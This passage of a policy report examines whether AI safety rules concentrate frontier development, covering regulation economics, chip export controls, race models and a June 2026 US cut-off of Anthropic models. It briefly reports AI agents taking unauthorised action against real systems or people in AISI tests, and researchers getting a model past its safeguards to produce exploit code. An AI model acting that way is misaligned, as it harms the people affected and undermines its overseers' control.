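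Part of this could happen in AI. Under the GDPR, a website that shares its visitors' data with a careless supplier can itself be penalised, so a large, familiar supplier feels safer. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way, and a European law might therefore lead European customers to favour American developers. But the GDPR would be a poor guide to the number of frontier developers, because it covers suppliers of almost every size, whereas the heaviest AI duties begin at a compute threshold that most small companies never reach.

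*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, found a larger effect on new products. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. The GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many app makers are one or two people with hardly any revenue, so even a small fixed cost can be enough to stop them. The study is therefore less relevant to companies that can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP than to the much smaller developers in the Act's lower tier.

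A threshold can also encourage companies to stay small. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French labour laws that take effect when a company has 50 employees. They found an unusually large number of companies just below that size and a sharp drop above it.

The equivalent in AI would be a cluster of models just under 10^25 FLOP. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, put the number of models above the threshold at about 33 in July 2025, a month before the duties began, so the threshold had not deterred the leading developers. Switzerland's Apertus is below it, at about 6 × 10^24, but a public project with a limited budget would probably have stopped there anyway. It would be more concerning if several well-funded European companies started training models at 9 × 10^24.

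### Moving abroad

Environmental economists have studied for decades whether strict rules drive factories away. Under the American Clean Air Act, polluting plants had to meet stricter rules in counties that had failed national air-quality standards. Michael Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared plant growth in both groups of counties from 1972 to 1987. The counties with stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs and $75 billion of output in polluting industries, relative to the others. Some of that activity may have moved to neighbouring counties, so the country probably lost less.

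Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Hanna found that the Clean Air Act led the companies it regulated to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. These companies did not particularly favour developing countries, where rules were presumably weaker.

Trade figures also suggest a modest effect. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most, but for the average industry those costs accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in trade. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2022) examined the EU's carbon market and found no sign that companies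 had shifted emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

These studies concern rules that apply where a factory is located, whereas the AI Act applies to AI offered in the EU, wherever it was developed. So relocation should be rarer than it was among polluting industries, at least for companies that want European customers.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) points out two gaps in the reach of the EU AI Act. A company could train its model outside the EU and exploit doubt about whether European copyright law applies there. The Act covers foreign systems whose output is meant for use in the EU, but a company could put a human decision-maker between the system and the European user, then argue that the output came from a person. The first gap could lead companies to move training runs, and the data centres that host them, out of the EU without relocating themselves.

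Rules that depend on where a company trains its model, as New York's partly do, resemble pollution rules more closely. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that American industries with high pollution-control costs tended to be the hardest to move. This had hidden some of the effect of regulation in earlier studies. Training a model is comparatively easy to move, because a company can rent computing in another country and send its data there. A middle power that attached costly requirements to the place of training could therefore lose that work quickly.

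European technology companies were already moving abroad before the AI Act. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness counted 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion. Forty moved their headquarters abroad, most to the United States. The report attributes this largely to the American supply of venture capital and the size of the American market. A government that wanted to keep companies like Mistral would gain more by improving their access to capital than by repealing safety duties.

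### Withdrawing products

There is better evidence that companies withhold products, at least for a time. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. Prović, an official at the EU's AI Office, says developers have put pressure on regulators with similar threats to delay European releases.

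Several companies have carried out such delays under other laws:

- OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator intervened.
- Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about four months after it opened in the United States and Britain.
- Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama models that could process images, starting in 2024. It blamed uncertainty about European regulation.
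- Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after the American launch, citing EU competition law.

None of these cases resulted from the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and most ended within months. Companies would probably respond to those duties in a similar way, usually by releasing products late in large markets. Smaller markets may have to wait longer. Google didn't offer Bard in Canada until February 2024, although Canada had no AI law in force. Leicht argues that a country without a strong industry that uses AI could become unprofitable to serve in full, particularly if compliance or localisation adds to the cost. He thinks even the EU's market has recently started losing its appeal to AI companies.

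A foreign company's withdrawal does not directly stop anyone from developing models in the country it leaves, and it could even help local developers by removing a competitor. But users there, including programmers and researchers, lose access to the best tools. Withdrawal therefore concentrates access to AI in fewer countries more clearly than it concentrates development.

### Whether EU rules spread abroad

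A company that followed the EU's rules everywhere would have little reason to move or to withhold a model from Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". One condition Bradford identified is that a company cannot cheaply treat one market differently from the rest. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two forms of the effect, one in which companies outside the EU choose to comply and one in which governments elsewhere adopt similar laws.

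CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks comparable to the EU's, while Peru had two laws based on the EU model but lacked the oversight to make them work.

It is less clear what companies will do. Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about Bradford's condition. Christoph thinks a company can confine most AI compliance to one market, and Iradukunda thinks it cannot. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's argument as a contrast with the GDPR. To comply with that law, companies had to rebuild the systems that collected and stored their data, and afterwards it made no sense to run a weaker system elsewhere.

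In the earlier example, the small developer spent 1.5 million euros a year on staff and documents, which it could largely confine to Europe, and 4 million on testing and security. Protecting a model's weights to meet EU rules protects them everywhere, and a company needs to run a test only once to know the result. By this measure, Iradukunda is right about nearly three-quarters of the spending. But Christoph is right about what other countries would see, because the company could keep its test results and incident reports to itself outside the EU. It could also use different filters in different countries, so that the same model refuses different requests.

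In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph also describes how the EU could make splitting less attractive. He imagines a developer's compliance team choosing between documents for Europe alone and a set that regulators elsewhere could also use. If the shared set were cheaper than preparing a separate one for each country, companies would choose it without any other government passing a law. Christoph expects this to work best in countries that import AI. Countries that want their own industry may prefer domestic rules, even at a higher cost, to build local testing skills.

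Similar behaviour in different countries would not prove that the EU caused it. Prović argues that the Code mostly turns existing international norms into law, including commitments that companies already made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, compares the expectation that the Act will set a global standard with the more modest view that it is one approach among several.

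A new developer in a middle power outside the EU would have an easier time if EU requirements spread less widely. A company in Seoul could sell at home first, under Korean rules, and take on the European paperwork once it had the revenue to pay for it. If large customers everywhere came to expect EU-style documents, the company would need them from the start.

### Chip rules with security conditions

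American export rules are the only case in which a security regime directly set how much computing a country could host. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the rule's aims as stopping hostile states from misusing American AI and making sure that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

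The AI diffusion rule divided the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, faced few restrictions. The rule barred exports to China, Russia and other adversaries. About 120 countries in between faced caps, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the limits for that middle group in H100 chips or their equivalent. An organisation could import up to 1,700 without a licence. Beyond that, organisations without special approval shared a national limit of 50,000, which could double if their government signed an agreement with the United States. A company that met strict security requirements could receive up to 320,000. The rule also placed controls on the weights of the most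 advanced closed models.

Of the 19 countries in Schwab and colleagues' sample (the twentieth jurisdiction is the EU), eleven were in the capped group, including Brazil, India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE. Under these limits, none of them could have hosted a domestic frontier developer, even one that met every security condition. SpaceXAI has the least computing power of the five American developers, but its 615,000 H100 equivalents are still twelve times the basic national limit and almost twice what a company with full security approval could buy.

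The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so the rule never had this effect. That month, the UAE and the United States announced plans for the UAE's five-gigawatt campus. At the chip densities used earlier for Canada, the campus would hold about 6 million H100 equivalents, nearly 20 times the limit for an approved company. The UAE still had to accept American conditions, but it could negotiate them.

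American officials considered a worldwide system again in early 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described a draft that would have required US permission for almost every export of AI chips, with no general exemption for allies. For orders of 200,000 chips or more, according to Reuters, officials considered asking the buyer's country either to invest in American data centres or to give security guarantees. A condition that a country can meet by investing is partly a trade demand, so not all of it is a cost of safety. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

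The rule now in force is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, most of which it formally cancels, including the controls on model weights. The US Bureau of Industry and Security put it into effect on 19 November 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

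American controls on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, are the longest test of whether limiting chips stops a country from developing advanced models. They have not stopped China, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the best public closed model in December. China has its own chip makers and a large domestic market and, until the November rule, had easier access to computing abroad. Most middle powers have none of these, so similar limits would probably affect them more.

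The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sale. So a qualifying American company can buy chips for a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian company needs one for the same chips. Brazil may still gain computing capacity, but American companies will find it easier than Brazilian companies to own that capacity.

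## What fewer developer countries would mean for global risk

Safety rules have done little so far to reduce the number of countries that develop frontier models. The need for money and chips limits the number much more, and may keep it at two for years. A government thinking of spending billions to become the third would want to know whether that would make the world safer. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they count different things.

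### Developers, countries and close rivals

Some writers count the organisations that train frontier models. Others count the countries where those organisations are based, or only the countries close enough to the lead to affect what the leaders do. An event can change one of these counts without changing the others.

| Event | Developers | Countries with a developer | Countries close to the lead |
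|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading American developers merge | One fewer | No change | No change |
| South Korea trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, a year behind the lead | One more | One more | No change |
| Chinese developers keep training large models but fall two years behind | No change | No change | One fewer |
| Several middle powers build one joint developer that reaches the frontier | One more | One more, with several owners | One more |

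*Sovereign by necessity?* cites an index in which the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI and all fifty top-ranked models. Rankings differ, however, and South Korea's ministry placed Motif 3 tenth in the world in August. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the American share of AI computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5.

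The risk of theft depends mainly on the number of developers, since each has weights that someone could steal. The number of countries matters more for a treaty, which needs the consent of governments. Racing, in which developers skimp on safety to stay ahead, depends on the number of close rivals.

### Fewer targets and fewer signatures

Suppose each developer independently had a 2 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. With five developers, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 per cent. With ten, it would be about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent figure is invented. The calculation also overstates the danger from a new developer in a middle power, because thieves gain less from a model that trails the frontier and nothing from stealing weights that the developer makes public.

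An agreement to limit dangerous AI would also be simpler if fewer countries could break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the scale of AI training and some kinds of AI research. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people.) The two governments don't trust each other, so the plan relies heavily on verification. Each additional country with a frontier developer would add data centres to inspect and another government that could refuse to cooperate. Countries without frontier developers would still have to join, because otherwise a developer could move its training to one that hadn't.

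### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal argument that a race with fewer competitors is safer. In its model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

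Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its skill and s, from 0 to 1, is its level of precaution. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by at most one point, so skill matters more than cutting corners when µ, the maximum possible skill, is large.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. The variable e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels where no team could do better by changing only its own.

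Start with the case where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n when there are n teams. The gain and the cost balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

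With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, out of a maximum of 1, and three teams each choose 1/3. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 50 to 67 per cent when a third team joins. Each team is less likely to win, so its own recklessness harms it less often, but reducing safety helps it as much as before.

In the other two cases, teams have more information. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level s = x / (e(n − 1) + 1), so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the team in second place. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

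| Setting | What teams know | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters little (µ = 1) | Nothing | 50% | 67% |
| | Own capability | 67% | 75% |
| | All capabilities | 67% | 75% |
| Medium enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (µ = 1) | Nothing | 0% | 33% |
| | Own capability | 56% | 63% |
| | All capabilities | 42% | 53% |
| Medium enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters a lot (µ = 4) | Nothing | 0% | 0% |
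| | Own capability | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| | All capabilities | 12% | 17% |

A third team raises the risk in seven of the nine rows. It lowers the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of three teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

With three teams, high enmity and µ = 1, halving enmity reduces the risk more than removing one team does, whatever the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

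The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the pressure to cut corners, but these percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and no government, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and an unsafe system from a company in fourth place can do harm too.

### Whether a distant follower matters

Suppose both developers know each other's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than 0.3 below the leader's. If the leader chooses 0.6, the runner-up would have to go just below 0.3 to win, for an expected payoff of about 0.3. Letting the leader win would also give it 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. The runner-up gains nothing by racing, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 and still win, with a 40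 per cent chance of disaster.

In this version of the model, only the gap between first and second place affects the risk. A third team with a capability of 0.2 changes nothing, because it is further behind than the runner-up. A third team at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1, which lowers the leader's safety to 0.2 and doubles the chance of disaster to 80 per cent.

A middle-power developer a year behind the frontier would resemble the team at 0.2. It would add one to the count of developer countries but barely affect how much the leading American and Chinese companies hurry. This assumes the gap stays the same. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, once AI automates most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, so a follower would matter even less.

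The model leaves out what a follower does with its results. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if a follower stayed four months behind the leaders and published its weights, governments and companies would have only four months to prepare defences before terrorists and hostile states could use the same abilities. Leicht added that American developers would also have only four months to sell a model before a free one undercut it.

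A European or Korean model four months behind the leaders would give them a commercial reason to hurry, even if it could never overtake them. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro is already closer to the leaders, so such a model would add little to this pressure while Chinese companies keep publishing their models. If Chinese companies stopped, the European or Korean model could become the main source of the pressure.

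### Safe gaps and dangerous gaps

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead is always safer when all capabilities are known. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a more complicated result for states competing over a risky technology such as military AI. Their model has two states, each with a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can use the technology now or wait until it understands it better.

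A state that uses the most powerful version it can build has the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version that it understands better is safer. At level 3 the technology works perfectly, so states can benefit from waiting. Each state loses 1 in a disaster and e, its enmity, if its rival wins, where e is always less than 1.

A simplified calculation shows why a state that is behind might gamble. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it uses the best version of its AI now, it has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance that nothing happens and it later loses. If disaster counts as a loss of 1, losing as e and winning as 0, its expected loss is 0.10 + 0.60e from trying and e from waiting. Trying is better if e is above 0.25, meaning that losing is more than a quarter as bad as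 disaster. If its chance of winning is only 5 per cent and its chance of disaster is still 10 per cent, trying is better only if e is above 0.67.

A lagging country cuts corners on safety when it is both hostile and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. If it catches up, it can reach the same performance with a system it understands better, and the shared risk falls. If it is less hostile or too far behind to win, it doesn't cut corners, and the risk is lower while the gap remains.

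In the model, partial safety improvements can also raise total risk. If research makes the most powerful version somewhat safer, a state that had used only a weaker, safer version may switch to it.

Stafford and colleagues extended the model to three states, which is closer to a world where a middle power joins the United States and China. The safest arrangement is one leader with two laggards when enmity is low or the laggards are not very capable, and a three-way tie when enmity and the laggards' capability are both high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either of these.

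Most middle powers would probably have low enmity in the model. Stafford and colleagues give the example of Britain, which would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with an American weapon. A follower that is allied to one leader and a year behind is unlikely to gamble on safety, so the dangerous pair is the United States and China. Pushing China slightly further behind could make it more reckless, though a large enough gap could make it give up.

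Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on the model to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap between great powers. They think it may be better to reduce enmity or persuade both sides not to use the technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a related model to study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is in a middle range.

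### Concentrated power, shared failures and scrutiny

If only two countries have frontier developers, their governments and a few companies gain a great deal of power over everyone else. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he worries that companies are using safety to justify deciding who can work at the frontier, and he proposes a well-funded research commons, open to serious researchers, that could compete with those companies.

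A world with few developers would also have more shared failures. Schwab and colleagues point out that every product built on a model inherits the abilities and weaknesses the model acquired in training. If hospitals in forty countries use the same model, a flaw in it can affect all of them on the same day. More developers would reduce this risk only if their models were really different. A middle-power model trained on the answers of a leading American model might inherit its flaws.

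Fewer developer countries could also mean less outside scrutiny, because people who have trained large models know where to look for problems. Britain's example suggests that a country can have good testers without a frontier company of its own. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AISI recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people. However, AISI sees only the models that companies submit, and it can recruit from Google DeepMind's London office, which most middle powers cannot do.

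Whether concentration would weaken support for treaties is less clear. A government with no AI industry has less to bargain with and may see little reason to spend money enforcing an agreement about other countries' companies. Yet the demanding draft laws in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria suggest that governments with little AI industry may still want strict rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries with less AI industry may even regulate more ambitiously, but their evidence can't settle the question.

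Some of these governments may also have had little chance to take part. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. None was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia.

Countries without an AI industry may follow the leading country they depend on. Brookings describes how Japan, South Korea and later the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, minerals and energy. It concludes that middle powers default to such arrangements when they have not built their own. Tran (2026) argues more hopefully in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that "technological swing states" can mediate between rival systems of rules. These states need technical capacity as well as diplomatic flexibility, so there would be fewer of them if AI expertise left most countries.

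### When careful developers leave first

The effect of losing a developer depends on which one leaves. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build a dangerous system first, and their chances of causing a disaster with it are 2, 4, 6 and 8 per cent. The average risk is 5 per cent. If the most careful one leaves, the average of the other three is 6 per cent. To bring the average back to 5 per cent, the remaining developers would have to cut their risk by a sixth, which they might do if they felt less pressure to race.

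Strict rules could cause this kind of selection if only careful governments adopted them. Developers in those countries would bear a cost that competitors elsewhere would not. Developers that already cared about safety might also be more likely to set up in a country with strict rules, or to obey the rules instead of avoiding them.

In the race model, the effect of a safety law depends heavily on whom it covers. Suppose again that the leader has a capability of 0.9, the runner-up has 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. Without a law, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. Now suppose the leader's government requires a safety level of at least 0.8.

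The runner-up can overtake the leader by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, for a payoff of about 0.5. Letting the leader win would give it only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so it overtakes. The law has made the better team safer but also caused it to lose, and the chance of disaster rises to about 50 per cent.

If the law covers both teams, the chance of disaster instead falls to zero. The runner-up cannot cut its precautions below 0.8, and at that level it cannot win, so the leader can take complete precautions without losing. The result is artificially clean, but it supports rules that apply to every developer selling in a market, as the EU's do. Even those rules do not cover a developer that avoids Europe, or a model used only internally outside the EU.

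The selection problem mostly concerns future rules, because today's compliance costs are too small to make a careful developer give up. A requirement for the highest level of security, or a wait of several months that applied only to one country's companies, could be enough to make a careful developer give up.

### One Western project or several

Some American policymakers have called for a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Such an effort would reduce the number of developers but not the number of countries developing frontier AI.

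*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines three consequences of merging Western AGI projects into one.

If Western AI development were combined into one project, companies would no longer compete with each other, though teams inside the project might. But competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and want to seem more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead and more time to slow down later. It might also lead China to combine its own projects, and a larger bureaucracy could slow the Western one.

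Merging AI companies into one project would leave fewer systems to protect from weight theft and bring more government help to protect them. The project would also be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and perhaps start earlier. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to defend than the separate companies had combined. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep weights from criminals and small states than from China, which has the most resources for an attack.

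A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose its mistakes, and no commercial need to share its best models. It would probably also work more closely with the American government, and Forethought worries that a small group could use the project to seize control of the United States. The project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but it could withdraw that access more easily than several competing developers could.

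Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse than several, mainly because it would concentrate power. It stresses that the question is very uncertain and cautions readers against being confident that centralising would be good. Critics of having several projects can reply that each extra project is another chance for someone to build a dangerous system by mistake. This argument is strongest if a single mistake could be catastrophic and the projects do not learn from each other.

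Other proposals would give more countries a say without adding developers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The United States would run it day to day, other member countries would have real influence over a few decisions, and non-members would share the benefits. Forethought considers this unusually feasible for an international project and expects it to reduce catastrophic risk significantly compared with a US-only project.

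Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, suggests that private companies could lead AGI development with international investors and government support. He prefers this to nationalisation, and it could work with one leading company or several. Foreign investors would get a financial stake, but a minority shareholding might give them little influence over safety.

These plans could ease the trade-off between racing and concentrated power, because governments can have a say without developing frontier AI themselves. But a government with a vote on a few decisions still depends on the United States to honour the arrangement once the technology becomes much more valuable.

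### Whether middle powers can influence frontier safety

If a middle power can influence frontier developers through its own laws and purchases, it loses less by not having a frontier developer of its own. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that this influence is mostly an illusion. He treats rules on market access as attempts to control development, because companies can't easily build a completely separate product for each market.

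Leicht expects such rules to fail when they become expensive. A developer that finds a European requirement too burdensome can ask the American government to pressure the EU, which has other interests to protect. He also argues that the approach worked better when few politicians paid attention to technology law. American officials now watch for foreign rules that affect their companies, and he thinks no American government would let other countries decide how it develops AI.

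He goes further and says the attempt does harm, because it lets American opponents describe safety rules as a foreign import and makes safety advocates in middle powers seem willing to give up their country's interests. He would rather they work on defences against misuse, the economic damage AI could do to countries that don't build it, and preventing conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) also says that middle powers do not control whether or how companies build AI, but can still compete on how well they adopt it.

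Defenders of European rules answer that developers do respond to them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the Code will move frontier companies towards measurably safer practices. The think tank interface notes that the Code is linked to an enforceable law, unlike the voluntary commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker expected visible effects by mid-2026.

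Leading companies published fuller safety frameworks before the legal deadlines, which gives these defenders some support. But a company can publish a better framework without building a safer model, and American state laws encouraged some of the same changes. Europe has not yet forced a leading developer to make an expensive change against the American government's wishes, and Leicht doubts that it can.

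Leicht also questions whether Europe's transparency duties add much to California's. They add more than he suggests, because California has no equivalent of the AI Office's powers to test and restrict models.

Schwab and colleagues found that most middle powers already do what Leicht recommends, since most of their provisions concern how people use AI. They think middle powers could gain more influence over developers through testing. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's has the power to act on what it finds.

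A smaller state could use some of that power indirectly by recording serious incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU's Code and sharing the record with the AI Office, which could then act on it. Large economies could also ask for the same safety evidence when they buy AI, which would give developers a commercial reason to provide it.

Other replies rely on supply chains. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj concedes that ASML's monopoly on the machines needed for the most advanced chips has given Europe almost no leverage over American policy, because the United States can retaliate on defence, finance and trade. The post proposes that middle powers bargain together, pooling strengths such as Dutch machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy. The proposal's goal is access to frontier models, but the same coalition could ask for safety tests or incident reports.

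Forethought suggests an extreme way to make such a bargain last. Allies would have a kill switch to disable American data centres if the United States later cut off their access to AI. This could deter the United States from breaking its promise, but the switch would also be a new target for sabotage and a new source of crisis between allies.

Leicht is probably right that a single middle power cannot force an American or Chinese developer to slow down. The replies are more convincing about smaller demands for things like information, access for testers and evidence before a purchase. Leicht also allows that middle powers could affect development again if they first became stronger.

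### When concentration lowers or raises risk

These arguments point to a set of conditions that an adviser can check when a country might gain or lose a frontier developer.

| Condition | Fewer developer countries is probably safer if... | Fewer developer countries is probably more dangerous if... |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the lead | The missing developer would have been close behind the leaders | It would have been far behind and put little pressure on them |
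| Relations between rivals | It would have been hostile to the leaders and willing to gamble | It would have been allied to a leader, or the remaining rivals are hostile and unequal |
| Care | It would have been less careful than the others | Strict rules drove out a careful developer and left the others alone |
| Release of weights | It would have published dangerous abilities sooner than anyone else | Similar open-weight models are already available |
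| Outside checks | Other governments can still test the remaining models | Their expertise and access would disappear with the developer |
| Agreement | The remaining governments are willing to limit themselves | They use their position to avoid limits |

Mistral is behind the frontier, is based in a country allied to the United States, and follows the EU's Code. Given these conditions, global risk would probably rise slightly if it stopped training large models. The leading companies would face almost as much pressure to race, and Chinese companies would still publish the weights of stronger models, but Europe would lose engineers who understand how large models are built.

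A rich state that caught up with the leaders, kept its tests secret and refused to join any agreement could make the other developers hurry, even if it was friendly to one of them.

South Korea's planned project falls between these cases but is much closer to Mistral's. It would probably trail the leaders by too much to speed them up, so fear of adding to the race is a weak reason to cancel it. Its contribution to global safety would depend on whether it shares its tests with other governments and whether it publishes weights more dangerous than those already available.

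## Choosing whether to build alone, build jointly, follow behind or buy

A middle power can train frontier models by itself, share the cost with other countries, stay some months behind the frontier, or buy access to foreign models. Almost every government already buys access, and the main advantage of the other three routes is protection against a foreign government cutting it off. Until June 2026 nobody knew how such a cut-off would work in practice.

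### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending against cyberattacks. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

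According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department sent a letter on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working.

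Anthropic complied but disagreed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. That is the company's own account, and the government has not published its letter. Tech Policy Press notes a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

The order relied on a broad reading of the law. The department cited its powers to control emerging technologies essential to national security and to keep American technology away from foreign military intelligence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that the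 department had exceeded its powers.

On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Its new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models, along with computing power to test them.

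#### What allies lost

Users outside the United States lost Fable 5 for 18 full days. Customers who used it through the large cloud platforms lost it at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic and not on the platforms. The British MP Al Carns said in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. But Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older, less capable models.

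American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign cyber defenders did, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its foreign partners. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order still applied to British users. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 American and allied experts signed an open letter within a week, asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

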